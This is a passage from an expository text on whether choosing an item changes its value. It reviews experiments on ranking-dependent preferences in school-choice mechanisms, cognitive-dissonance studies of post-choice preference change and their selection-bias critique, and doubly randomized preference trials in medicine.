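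Many school systems use a strategy-proof mechanism called deferred acceptance. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. No place is final until the applications stop, so a student loses nothing by trying for her favourite first. Serial dictatorship is the special case in which every school ranks the students in the same random order.

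These results assume that a good is worth the same to a person wherever she ranked it. Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, questioned this after talking to school officials who preferred the Boston mechanism because it gives more families their first choice. Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told them that parents simply do not like getting something they ranked low. The economists write a person's utility from good x as

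u(x) = v(x) + ρ(rank of x)

where v(x) is the value of the good itself, which plays the part of choiceless utility, and ρ is whatever its position on the list adds or takes away. They expect ρ to fall as the position gets worse. Somebody who gets her fourth choice may be disappointed, may feel that she has lost to the others, or may suspect that a good nobody else wanted is not much good.

### Valuing a backpack twice

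Kloosterman and Troyan tried to measure ρ with 200 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. In the first part, each student valued 20 objects, which they could inspect in the room. For each object, the computer told the student that she had been given it and asked whether she would keep it or exchange it for various sums from $1 to $50. A second screen narrowed her valuation to within two cents.

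In the second part, groups of five students ranked five of these objects. The students' first valuations averaged $28.24 for a backpack, $22.56 for a water bottle, $9.11 for a notebook, $6.53 for a mug and $5.33 for a set of pens. Half the students received their objects through serial dictatorship and half through the Boston mechanism. Each student then valued her object again in the same way. One decision was carried out, and 56 students went home with an object instead of money.

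Subtracting the first valuation from the second gives what the economists call net value. If the value of the object itself has not changed, v cancels and only ρ is left.

Under serial dictatorship, net value averaged +$2.87 for students who received their first-ranked object. It fell almost steadily with rank, to −$0.69 for those who received their fifth. A statistical test for a downward trend gave a p-value of 0.019. Under the Boston mechanism, net value was only about +$0.60 for a first-ranked object, and the test found no trend (p = 0.618). The estimated change in net value for each step down the list depends heavily on what the economists hold constant:

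| | Serial dictatorship | Boston | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank alone | −$0.88 | +$0.10 | |
| Allowing for first valuation, attitude to risk and other characteristics | −$1.24 | −$1.81 | −$1.55 |
| Allowing for which object the student received | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The serial dictatorship figures are only marginally significant. Kloosterman and Troyan describe the evidence as mixed.

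The +$2.87 doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the object on its value. The second valuation had a one-in-two chance of being the decision that counted, compared with one in 44 for each task in the first part, so students may have felt more like owners in the second part. People tend to value things more when they feel they own them. That would raise every net value, so the economists compare ranks only with one another. Their theory depends on the $3.56 gap between first and fifth. The experiment can't show whether a first-ranked backpack is worth more to a student than one she is simply given.

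### A rank effect when rank does not matter

The gap between ranks could also appear with ρ equal to zero if ownership added more value to more valuable things. Kloosterman and Troyan point out that an equal boost for every object would not cause a gap. Suppose feeling like an owner adds 10% to an object's value. The average backpack then gains $2.82 and the pens gain 53 cents. Students who received the backpack had mostly ranked it near the top, and those who received the pens had mostly ranked them near the bottom, so net value would fall with rank.

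The last row of the table fits this explanation. When the economists let each object have its own effect on net value, the backpack gained about $10 more than the mug under serial dictatorship and the bottle gained about $7.50 more, while rank no longer had a significant effect. They are wary of this result because rank and object are so closely correlated that 100 students per mechanism are too few to separate their effects. The backpack could equally have seemed to gain value because people had ranked it first.

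Students' tastes may also have changed between the two valuations, while they answered a questionnaire, read the rules, worked through an example and practised for up to eight minutes against the computer. Suppose two students both valued the bottle at $20 at first. One then remembers that her old bottle leaks, and now values the new one at $26. The other remembers that he already owns three, and now values it at $14. She ranks it first, he ranks it third, and by luck each receives it in their own group. Net value is +$6 for the first-ranked bottle and −$6 for the third-ranked one, though neither student cares about rank. This is a selection effect like the one with the tea drinkers, except that here it comes from changes in taste.

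There is some evidence against drift. The regressions included a marker for students who had ranked their object higher than their first valuations implied. Drift should have given these students higher net values, but the estimates for the marker were slightly negative and not significant. This yes-or-no marker is a crude measure of drift, however, because it misses any change in taste that did not alter the ranking.

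The Boston result appears only when the analysis controls for the first valuation and other characteristics, which is a problem because first valuations contain errors. Suppose two students both value the bottle at $20, but it is really worth $24 to one and $16 to the other. The first student will probably rank it higher. Their second valuations will be more accurate on average, so net value is +$4 for the student who ranked it higher and −$4 for the other. Comparing people with the same first valuation can therefore produce a rank effect from valuation errors alone, and the same error can look like an effect of choosing in other kinds of experiment. Comparing by rank alone avoids this error, and that comparison found no rank effect under the Boston mechanism.

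Students may also have wanted to be consistent. Kloosterman and Troyan correctly argue that a wish to repeat the first valuation would only hide an effect. But a student who has just ranked the backpack first may also feel she ought to ask a high price for it, which would exaggerate the effect.

Asking students to value all five objects again just before they ranked them would have dealt with drift and most of the noise. As things stand, the serial dictatorship result is weak evidence that rank matters, and the Boston result adds very little.

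### Why an untruthful ranking can be best

If rank does matter, even a little, strategy-proof mechanisms are no longer strategy-proof. In the earlier example of serial dictatorship with three goods, suppose that Zoe gets 3 extra points from receiving whatever she ranked first, and that Iris and Tom rank truthfully.

| Zoe's place in the order | Zoe ranks truthfully | Zoe puts the bottle first |
|---|---|---|
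| First | 10 + 3 = 13 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Second | 8 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 7.33 | 7.67 |

Putting the bottle first doubles her chance of getting the item she ranks first, from one in three to two in three. She benefits from this whenever getting that item adds more than 2 points, the difference in value between the backpack and the bottle. An official who reads her list will conclude that she likes the bottle best. If he then gives her a bottle directly, outside any mechanism, she gets 8 when a backpack would have given her 10.

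Meisner (2022), in *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness*, showed that even a small extra utility can change which list is best to submit. Suppose Zoe knows that she is last in the order. She will get the leftover good whatever she writes, so her list affects only where she ranked that good. Her best list puts the mug first, because it is the good most likely to be left over, and the backpack last. This is true even for a tiny ρ, however much she would love the backpack. In general, any ranking of acceptable goods is the best one to submit under some beliefs about what will be available.

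If Zoe thinks that every combination of goods might be available when her turn comes, the truthful ranking is still best for her when ρ is small enough. Meisner proves that it is best for every possible ρ exactly when no other list would give her a better chance of getting one of the goods in its top k positions, for any k. Roughly, the goods she wants most must also be the easiest to get. The truthful ranking is also safe if she has no idea which goods are hard to get.

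Some behaviour in an experiment by Shengwu Li fits this pattern. Groups of four people ranked four sums of money, the largest of them $1.25, under serial dictatorship, after each person saw a score that hinted at their place in the order. Meisner reports that among people with the worst score, only 61.1% ranked the sums from largest to smallest, and 17.8% ranked them in exactly the reverse order. But people who are probably last lose almost nothing by submitting a bad ranking, so carelessness would also be most common among them.

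The Virginia students' lists are also hard to interpret because the notebook, mug and pens were close in value, so a small error in a valuation could reverse their order. Only 40% of lists under serial dictatorship and 37% under the Boston mechanism matched the order of the student's first valuations. In earlier experiments with deferred acceptance, in which people ranked sums of money, usually 55% to 85% of lists were truthful. The lower figures are what one would expect if rank matters, but they may also reflect such errors. When the economists ignored differences of up to $2, the figures rose to 58% and 53%. About 78% of students put their most valued object first under either mechanism.

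Caring about rank also changes which mechanism is better. Suppose Iris and Tom also get the 3 extra points for a first choice, and that they rank the backpack first while Zoe ranks the bottle first. None of them can gain by submitting a different list under either rule. The Boston mechanism always gives two people their first choice, for a total of 10 + 8 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 25 points. Under serial dictatorship, when Zoe comes last in the order, the bottle goes to somebody who ranked it second, so the total averages 24.

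Kloosterman and Troyan prove a general version of this for goods like theirs, where two are much better than the rest and everyone agrees on the order. In the experiment, the second valuations added up to $90.29 per group under serial dictatorship and $89.97 under the Boston mechanism, which is not a significant difference. A referee suggested that a feeling about rank might be a bias that welfare comparisons should leave out, which is the same dispute as the one over Ruth's regret. The first valuations added up to $82.25 and $85.75, and that difference isn't significant either.

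### Fear of disappointment

People might avoid ranking a favourite first because they do not want to get their hopes up. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, applied a theory by Kőszegi and Rabin in which people compare what they get with what they had expected, and bad news hurts more than good news pleases. Each school on a person's list then contributes

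2pm − p(1 − p)(λ − 1)m

to her utility, where m is the value of the school, p is her chance of ending up there, and λ is how many times more a disappointment hurts than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases. The first term covers the school itself and the pleasure of looking forward to it. The second is the average cost of waiting for news that may be bad.

Suppose Zoe is certain of a place at her local school, which is worth 1 to her, and has an even chance at a better school, which is worth 2. Let λ be 3.

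| | Better school | Local school | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ranks the better school first | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| She ranks the local school first | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| An official places her in the better school | 4 | 0 | 4 |

She ranks the local school first, and with these chances she would do so as long as the better school was worth less than three times as much to her as the local one. An official who places her in the better school without asking does her twice as much good as one who follows her list.

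This account resembles caring about rank, but Meisner points out that the two differ when the outcome is certain. If Zoe knows that she will get the mug whatever list she submits, fear of disappointment gives her no reason to prefer one list to another, but if she cares about rank, she will put the mug first.

Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalysed Li's data and estimated a λ of about 2. The observed lists were more than ten million times likelier under that value than under a model in which people only make random mistakes, and make fewer when mistakes are expensive. This is strong evidence against the random-mistake model, but weaker evidence against the explanation that people misunderstand the rules.

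In *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?*, Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2024) removed most of the mechanism's rules. Their 421 participants, mostly students in Aachen, ranked two jobs that paid €10 and €4, knowing that they were sure to get one. Half of them faced an 85% chance that only the €4 job would be open, a 5% chance that only the €10 job would be, and a 10% chance that both would be. Under the theory, almost anyone strongly averse to disappointment should then rank the €4 job first, but only 7.5% of this group did. In the other group, where the two jobs were about equally likely to be the only one open, almost nobody should rank the €4 job first, and 3.8% did. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and it was small compared with the 14% to 75% of lists that were untruthful in earlier experiments.

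Chen and colleagues note that their design cannot separate disappointment from caring about rank, so the result counts against both. Putting the €4 job first raises the chance of getting one's first choice from 15% to 95% and costs an average of 60 cents (10% of €6). Anyone who would pay more than 75 cents to get a first choice instead of a second should therefore rank that job first. The estimates from Virginia were around a dollar per position, so if they applied to this group, most people in it should have ranked the worse job first. Perhaps people care less about the rank of a sum of money than about the rank of a backpack. Kloosterman and Troyan used real objects because they thought that experiments with money would miss some of these feelings.

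A larger experiment with more complicated rules found a pattern closer to the theory. In *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022) had 500 people each play ten school-assignment problems under one of four versions of deferred acceptance. In three versions, 33% to 48% of decisions departed from the truthful order when the person's chances at good schools were poor, compared with 19% to 22% when they were good. In the fourth version, schools make offers one after another and the student keeps the best so far. The theory predicts no departures in this version, and the rate was 16% to 19% whatever the person's chances.

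Dreyfuss and colleagues know of no theory of misunderstanding that predicts the whole pattern, though they accept that loss aversion does not explain the 16% to 22% who do not rank truthfully even when their chances are good. But the fourth version gives students less to misunderstand. People who mistake the mechanism for the Boston mechanism have a reason to avoid popular schools, which is why Chen and colleagues simplified the task. In the 2024 experiment *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, the patterns that fit loss aversion were weak overall and disappeared among participants who understood strategy-proofness well.

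### What a submitted ranking reveals

Researchers use families' ranked lists of schools to infer their preferences. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of this research, studies consistently find that reported preferences are correlated with a school's distance and other characteristics. This inference is safest when the mechanism is strategy-proof, because families then supposedly have no reason to rank schools untruthfully.

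Many people do not rank truthfully. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents, who ranked invented schools and could earn £55 for a place at the best one. Although 88% of participants passed a quiz on the rules, only 26% of parents ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance, about the same as the 22% of students. A person can know the rules and still not see that ranking truthfully is the best strategy. Parents nearly always put their favourite school first when they were sure of a place there. People who care about rank would do this, but so would people who wrongly think it is risky to put a competitive school first.

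Economists rarely know what people want outside the laboratory, except in cases such as university admissions in some countries, where applicants can rank the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. In studies from Hungary, Israel and Australia that Dreyfuss and colleagues reviewed in 2019, between 19% and 35% of lists that included such a programme failed to rank the funded place above the unfunded one. In Hungary, 12% to 19% of these lists cost the applicant about $3,000 to $3,500. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* reports that the funding in Israel came with no conditions.

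Hardly any applicants can have preferred to pay. They may have been sure they wouldn't get the money, misunderstood the system, or not wanted to hope for funding. Their chances of funding mattered, since more applicants ranked it untruthfully after a Hungarian reform made it harder to get in some subjects. Meisner cites a Mexican study in which 22% of students did not rank their favourite school first, and 23% of those students would have been admitted if they had.

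Under each of these explanations, people rank a school lower than they like it when they think it will be hard to get into, so their lists understate demand for the most competitive schools and for whatever makes them attractive. This may have happened when medical students ranked hospital residencies. In a separate online experiment with 1,714 medical students who had just been through the national match, 23% misreported their preferences in a similar task. If some students also ranked famous hospitals lower than they liked them in the real match, prestige mattered even more to them than their lists suggest, and the gap between their rankings and their expected happiness was wider than Benjamin and colleagues measured.

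How an official should respond to inaccurate lists depends on the cause. If families misunderstand the rules, v is still the right measure of a school's value to them, and better explanations would make lists more accurate. If they care about rank, explanations will not help, and Meisner advises against taking reported preferences at face value in policy decisions. His theory implies that lists are most reliable when people do not know which schools are popular or where they stand in the queue, and an earlier experiment found the most truthful rankings among people who knew least. Letting people pick in turn from what is left also removes the risk of rejection, and Li found that people chose more truthfully that way.

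Neither method measures what a school is worth to a family that never ranked it. A district that assigns places by address doesn't ask families to rank schools. If it starts asking for ranked lists, and families do care about rank, the same school becomes worth more to a family that ranked it first than to one with identical tastes that ranked it fourth. Surveying parents before and after the change would not be enough to measure this effect, because the families who ranked a school first would mostly be the ones who already liked it best.

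## Consumer goods picked or handed out

It is hard to arrange for two families with identical tastes to get the same school, one by choice and the other by assignment. The comparison is much easier with a snack or a toaster, because a researcher can decide at random who picks an item and who is given one. Randomizing doesn't remove the selection effect, but it lets the researcher work out the direction in which that effect biases the results.

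### Choosing from a bad menu

In *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*, Botti and Iyengar (2004) used laboratory studies and vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary situations) to compare people who picked an item (choosers) with people who were given one (nonchoosers). Choosers were more satisfied with what they got than nonchoosers when the options were attractive, and less satisfied when the options were unattractive.

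People predicted that they would be more satisfied if they chose, and they preferred to choose even where choosing left them less satisfied.

The result for unattractive menus is the more informative one. Suppose that people value four dull sandwiches at 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 10, each in a different order. Those who pick get a sandwich worth 4 to them, and those who receive one at random get 2.5 on average. As with the tea drinkers, selection favours the choosers, here by 1.5 points. If the nonchoosers still report half a point more, the effect of choosing must be −2:

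−0.5 = 1.5 − 2

If the researcher made sure both groups ate the same sandwiches, the selection effect would shrink but would still favour choosers. So selection can't explain why nonchoosers were happier with an unattractive menu, unless they got better items, but it could explain some or all of the choosers' advantage with an attractive one.

Botti and Iyengar found that the gap in satisfaction appeared before people had experienced what they got, and that intervening while people were deciding could narrow it. The loss therefore seems to come from the deciding. People who have to compare four dull sandwiches may notice what is wrong with each one, or they may feel restricted by the menu itself. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022), a review of this research, cites the 2004 studies as evidence that merely considering poor alternatives makes people feel less free.

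Self-blame is a third possibility. In *When Choosing Is Not Deciding*, Botti and McGill (2006) compared people who chose an outcome with people who were assigned the same one. When the options clearly differed, choosers were more satisfied with good outcomes and more dissatisfied with bad ones. When the options were hard to tell apart, choosing made no difference to satisfaction with either good or bad outcomes. Botti and McGill's explanation is that people feel responsible for an outcome, and so credit or blame themselves, only if they could tell the options apart when they chose. Sugden similarly suggested that regret depends on how far people blame themselves.

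Selection could also produce part of this pattern. People who can't tell the options apart can't pick their favourite, so choosers would lose their usual advantage. But selection would not make choosers more dissatisfied with a bad outcome, so their greater dissatisfaction is good evidence for blame.

The purpose of the choice also matters. According to Botti and colleagues, a 2011 experiment by Botti and McGill found that people were more satisfied with an option they had selected than with the same option imposed on them, but only when the researchers presented the choice as one made for pleasure rather than for a practical purpose. Botti and colleagues suggest that people feel less free when making a practical choice because it is less about expressing their taste and more about getting the right answer.

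The 2004 result makes it harder to interpret what people pay to keep a decision. Suppose a woman would give up a dollar to pick her own sandwich from the bad menu, but then enjoys it less than if somebody had handed it to her. An economist who counts the dollar as a gain in her satisfaction gets the sign of the effect wrong. She may want a say in what she eats for its own sake, as the medical students wanted prestige. But those students knew they were giving up happiness, while people in these studies expected choosing to make them more satisfied. At least part of the dollar may therefore reflect a wrong prediction of how satisfied she would be.

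### A box tied with string

In an older line of research, psychologists ask whether people come to like a thing more because they picked it. Jack Brehm began this work with *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), which tested a theory by his adviser, Leon Festinger. Festinger held that people feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts conflict with what they have done, and that they try to reduce it. Someone who chose a toaster over a lamp may be bothered by the lamp's good points. She can relieve the tension by deciding that the toaster is better than she had thought, and the lamp worse.

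Brehm told 225 women at the University of Minnesota that he was doing research for manufacturers. They rated eight goods, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each good was worth about $15 to $30. As payment, most of the women chose one of two goods, which Brehm had selected so that their ratings were either close together or far apart. He boxed the chosen item and put it with the woman's belongings. Another 30 women got no choice. Brehm gave them a good they had rated fairly highly and said he had picked it at random.

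Each woman then read invented research reports that listed good and bad points of four of the goods, and rated all eight again. At the end Brehm explained that nobody would take anything home, and only two or three women resented it.

High ratings tend to fall the second time, whatever people have done in between, because some of them were too high by accident. Brehm estimated this drift from the goods that had not been part of any choice or gift, and subtracted it. The table shows what was left:

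| | Good she received | Good she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between close goods, read about other goods | +0.26 | −0.66 |
| Chose between distant goods, read about other goods | +0.38 | −0.24 |
| Chose between close goods, read about both | +0.38 | −0.41 |
| Chose between distant goods, read about both | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Received a gift, read about it | 0.00 | |

Ratings of the chosen goods rose, and ratings of the rejected goods mostly fell. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. The spread was larger when the two goods had similar ratings at the start. Festinger's theory predicts this because a rejected good that was rated almost as highly as the chosen one has more good points to bother the chooser.

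The last row matters most for choiceless utility because it compares goods that women picked with goods they were given. Women who read about a good they had picked later rated it 0.11 or 0.38 points higher than expected. Women who read about a gift rated it exactly as expected, so having it in a box beside them did not raise its rating. Choosing a toaster seems to make it worth slightly more to a person than receiving it as a gift.

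Thirty women who had accidentally been offered similar goods, such as the toaster and the sandwich grill, did not fit the pattern. Brehm analysed them separately, and in three of the four groups the ratings of the chosen and rejected goods moved closer together. Each group had only four to eleven women, but the result resembles Botti and McGill's finding that choosing changes little when the options are much the same.

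Brehm also left out 48 women who had picked the good they had rated lower, and this exclusion mattered more than he thought.

### Two goods both rated 5

More than fifty years later, Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings would spread apart in this kind of experiment even if choosing had no effect on anyone's tastes.

Suppose Nora rates a lamp and a toaster at 5 each, but her ratings are imprecise, and her true liking is 5.4 for the lamp and 4.6 for the toaster. If a researcher asks her to pick one, she will probably take the lamp, because she likes it better. When she rates both again, her ratings will on average be close to 5.4 and 4.6. The chosen good will have gone up by 0.4 and the rejected one down by 0.4, a spread of 0.8, even though her tastes have not changed.

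Before she picks, nobody looking at her two 5s could predict which good would go up. Her choice supplies that information, and the researcher uses it to decide which good to label "chosen". The size of the spread depends on how well her choice reflects her tastes:

| How often Nora takes the lamp | Average spread |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.8 |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| 50% of the time, as if by tossing a coin | 0 |

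The argument needs three assumptions: ratings are right on average, they are not perfect, and choices depend at least partly on tastes. Chen and Risen turned it into a theorem. Suppose people first rate good x D points higher than good y. If their tastes are stable, the gap in their later ratings should also average D. Those who chose x must like it more, relative to y, than those who chose y do, so their later gap averages more than D, and the gap for those who chose y averages less than D. In both groups the ratings have moved in favour of the chosen good.

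Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. The doubtful step seems to be the claim that the later gap averages D. If somebody rates two goods at 7 and 5 but her true liking for them is 6.4 and 5.6, she will nearly always take the first one, and the gap between her ratings will then shrink from 2 points to about 0.8 because her first ratings were imprecise. Nora's first ratings were equal, so she had no gap to shrink.

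Whatever the status of the theorem, the problem it describes undermines Brehm's comparison between choosing a good and being given it. Some of the women who rated the toaster at 6 liked it less than that. If Brehm gave such a woman the toaster, he counted her lower second rating. If he let her choose, she might well take the lamp, and he would leave her out. The women who remained in the choice groups were therefore those whose high ratings were most likely to last. Brehm checked the 48 women he left out and found that their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they picked. But a woman who takes the good she rated lower has probably rated it too low, so her second rating should rise even if choosing has no effect.

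The same mistake can appear in choices as well as ratings. In 2007 Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom offered four-year-olds a choice between two things they seemed to like equally, then a choice between the rejected one and a third they seemed to like just as much. Only 37% took the previously rejected item, compared with 53% of children who had been given the first item without choosing. Chen and Risen pointed out that this difference need not mean, as it seemed to, that rejecting a thing made children like it less. If a child's choice reflects her tastes and she takes A over B, she must rank the three things ABC, ACB or CAB. B beats C in only one of those orders, so about a third of such children should take B even if their tastes never change.

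The wider spread for close goods also doesn't support Festinger's theory. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed tastes and imprecise ratings. The simulated people showed a clear spread after choosing between goods they had rated equally, but no noticeable one after an easy choice between a good they liked and one they didn't. An easy choice gives the researcher almost no new information, so it cannot produce much of a false spread.

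### Ranking twice before choosing

Chen and Risen addressed the problem by measuring the false spread and comparing it with the total. They asked 80 students in Chicago to rank fifteen art prints twice, and to choose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th the first time. Half of the students chose before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. In the second group, the choice cannot have caused any change between the two rankings, because it had not happened yet.

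Spread here is the number of places that the chosen print moved up plus the number that the rejected print moved down:

| | Chose between the two rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 students, each making twelve choices to win one poster | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 students, each certain to get the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, most of the spread appeared even among students who chose only after both rankings, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Chen and Risen then repeated Brehm's analysis on these data, comparing the students who had picked their 7th-ranked print between the rankings with everyone in the other group. The 7th print had gained 1.36 places on the 9th among the students who picked it, and had lost about 0.1 in the other group. This difference was statistically significant, so a researcher following Brehm's procedure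 would have concluded that choosing changes tastes. But among the students in the other group who later picked the 7th print, it had gained 1.14 places, nearly as many.

Students in the first experiment had only about an 8% chance of receiving any particular print they picked, so they may have felt little need to justify their choices. Chen and Risen ran the second experiment to make dissonance more likely. There the spread between chosen and rejected prints was one place wider when the choice came first (p = 0.06). If that figure is right, choosing causes about half of the usual spread, moving each print by half a place.

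### Choosing blind

The last row of Nora's table suggests another solution. If tastes have no influence on the choice, there is no false spread to subtract. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, did this by deceiving participants. They had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday there. They then told them that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen, too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. Only meaningless symbols flashed. After the person pressed a button, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones they had rated equally, with a star over the one they had supposedly chosen.

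When people rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for those they thought they had chosen, though by no more than about 0.12 of a point, and did not change for those they thought they had rejected. Sharot and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 19 and 20 other people, in which a computer openly picked the destination. Ratings of the computer's picks did not rise.

These experiments test the difference between chosen and assigned goods much better than Brehm's gift does. In all three, chance decided which destination each person got, so people's tastes could not have influenced it, and everyone saw the alternative. The experiments differed in whether people believed they had made the choice. The evidence is thin, however, because the holidays were imaginary, each group was small, and Izuma and Murayama note that the effect reaches the usual standard of significance only on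 a one-tailed test, which counts results in one direction.

The cover story also allows an explanation that has little to do with responsibility. Somebody who believes that her unconscious mind picked Greece over Thailand may conclude that she has always liked Greece. Sharot and colleagues mention this possibility, which comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people learn what they like partly by watching what they do. If Bem is right, her rating rises because she has received false information about her own tastes, not because choosing the destination made it better. Telling her that a computer had read her mind might raise her rating by the same amount without giving her any choice.

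Sharot and colleagues were following Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), who had studied four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*. The children chose without seeing what the objects were, and the monkeys only seemed to choose, since the experimenter had already decided what they would get. Both groups appeared to change their preferences after these choices, but not when the experimenter openly chose for them. Izuma and Murayama accept that the choices were free of the original flaw but doubt the measurements that followed. Egan and colleagues tested the children's new preferences with another blind choice, which can't reveal what a child prefers. They tested the monkeys' preferences with ten further choices, any of which might have changed them again.

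Johansson and colleagues (2013) had people choose between faces, then led them to believe that they had picked one they had in fact rejected. These people later chose the rejected face more often and rated it higher. This is hard to explain as an effect of imprecise ratings, because people probably liked the face they rejected less than the other one, and their later ratings should have shown that. As in the blind-choice experiment, though, people may simply have been drawing conclusions about their own tastes.

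### How much of the effect is real

Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from experiments that had dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier analysis of experiments that had mostly ignored the problem had put the effect at 0.61. Four results are not many, but they suggest that the usual method had more than doubled the estimated effect.

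*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined studies that used versions of the free-choice experiment without the flaw, and concluded that choosing does change preferences. This analysis is the best single reason to think the effect is real, and later work such as Lee and Holyoak (2023) cites it as the standard summary.

In the same year, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reported no effect. Alós-Ferrer had earlier helped to find evidence for the effect. In that experiment, the researchers took two items that a person had rated equally and paired one with something better and the other with something worse, so that the person would reject the first and accept the second without ever comparing them. Ratings of accepted items rose relative to those of rejected ones. Izuma and Murayama objected that the researchers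 had excluded choices that did not go as expected, which reintroduces the earlier problem, but the effect remained when the researchers counted every pair.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic thought there were serious shortcomings in the existing evidence that choosing an option makes people value it more. They ran a large online experiment that paid people according to their decisions. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from picking the most favourable analysis afterwards. They found no support for the effect and concluded that economists need not worry about it, at least when they study decisions under risk.

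The two findings may both be correct. Choosing a gamble hardly changes how much people value the sums it might pay, but their opinions of a painting or a Greek holiday are vaguer and easier to change. The null result supports using gambles to measure choiceless utility, since the measurements would go wrong if each answer changed how much people liked the sums in the next question. It gives less support for applying the same methods to household goods.

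It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In another study, Sharot and others measured people's preferences again three years after a choice. Preferences had changed more than in a control group on the first day, but according to Izuma and Murayama, the study did not report a significant difference three years later. If a small boost to a toaster owner's opinion fades within a week, it adds very little to what she gets from a toaster that lasts for years.

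Some evidence from brain scans suggests that preferences change while people are making up their minds, whereas Festinger thought they changed afterwards. Having to decide may make people look harder at what is distinctive about each option. If so, the thinking would cause the effect, and someone who is given a toaster after thinking carefully about toasters and lamps should value it as much as someone who picked it.

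For a planner, the fall in the value of rejected goods may matter as much as the rise in the value of chosen ones, because asking people what they want and then giving them something else could be worse than not asking. In three of Brehm's four choice groups, the good that a woman turned down lost at least 0.24 points. If she picks the toaster but the shop runs out and sends her the lamp, she may value the lamp less than if the shop had sent it without asking. Botti and colleagues mention a related finding, that people are less satisfied with a shop when some of its goods are out of stock, even if those are not the goods they wanted most. However, the evidence that rejected goods lose value is weaker than the evidence that chosen ones gain it, since Sharot and colleagues found no fall.

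The two lines of research seem to conflict over unattractive goods. If people reduce dissonance by talking themselves into liking what they picked, choosers should end up more satisfied than nonchoosers even with a dull sandwich, but Botti and Iyengar found the opposite. Perhaps choosers do come to like the sandwich a little more, but blaming themselves for it or having studied four bad sandwiches so closely lowers their satisfaction by more. Sharot's trick could separate these effects if it were used with unattractive food. One group would believe that they had picked a sandwich they had never compared with the others, and another group would know that a computer had picked it. If the first group enjoyed the sandwich more, the losses in Botti and Iyengar's studies would probably come from comparing bad options, and if they enjoyed it less, self-blame would be the more likely cause.

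## Patients who choose a treatment and patients assigned one

Patients who choose talking therapy over pills may do better than patients whose doctor sends them to therapy, but therapy may also suit them better. An ordinary clinical trial avoids this selection effect by assigning every treatment at random. Because no patient chooses, such a trial can't measure the effect of choosing. In 1989 the statistician Gerta Rücker proposed a trial that randomizes patients twice, now called a doubly randomized preference trial.

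### Randomizing twice

The first randomization determines whether a patient may choose between treatments A and B. The second assigns one of the two treatments to each patient who may not choose.

Researchers want to know how people who prefer B would do on A, and no group in the trial shows this directly. Those who may choose all take B, and those who may not choose are mixed in with people who prefer A. But the mixture has known proportions. If a share p of the patients who may choose pick A, about the same share of the patients assigned A would have picked it too, since chance decided who could choose. So

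mean of all assigned A = p × (result on A of people who prefer A) + (1 − p) × (result on A of people who prefer B)

The researcher takes the result of people who prefer A from those who chose it, and solves for the unknown:

result on A of people who prefer B = (mean of all assigned A − p × mean of A choosers) / (1 − p)

Suppose 60% of patients choose A and average 10 on some measure of health, while patients assigned A average 8.4. Then the 40% who prefer B must average (8.4 − 0.6 × 10) / 0.4 = 6 on A. The same calculation gives the average on B of people who prefer A.

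Qi Long, Roderick Little and Xihong Lin developed the statistics further in 2008, using a trial of education programmes for women with heart disease. They found that women were more likely to follow a programme if they preferred it. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* (Wing and Clark, 2017) shows that the design gives separate estimates of a treatment's effect on everybody, on the people who would take it and on the people who would not. These estimates help in planning an optional programme, whose effect depends on who signs up.

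The formula magnifies small errors because it divides by the share of people who prefer the other treatment. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) applied it to 227 women with heavy menstrual bleeding, treated with surgery or medication. Most of the women who could choose had no preference, so the formula also had to subtract their results. Surgery improved the average bleeding score by 12.1 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The estimated effect of preferring a treatment on its benefit was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 6.6, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

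The proportions may also change after the first randomization. In the same trial, 41 women who could not choose their treatment refused to take part after entering, compared with 5 who could choose. If the 41 had strong preferences, their refusal changed the mix of preferences among the women who stayed.

### A penalty that doesn't exist

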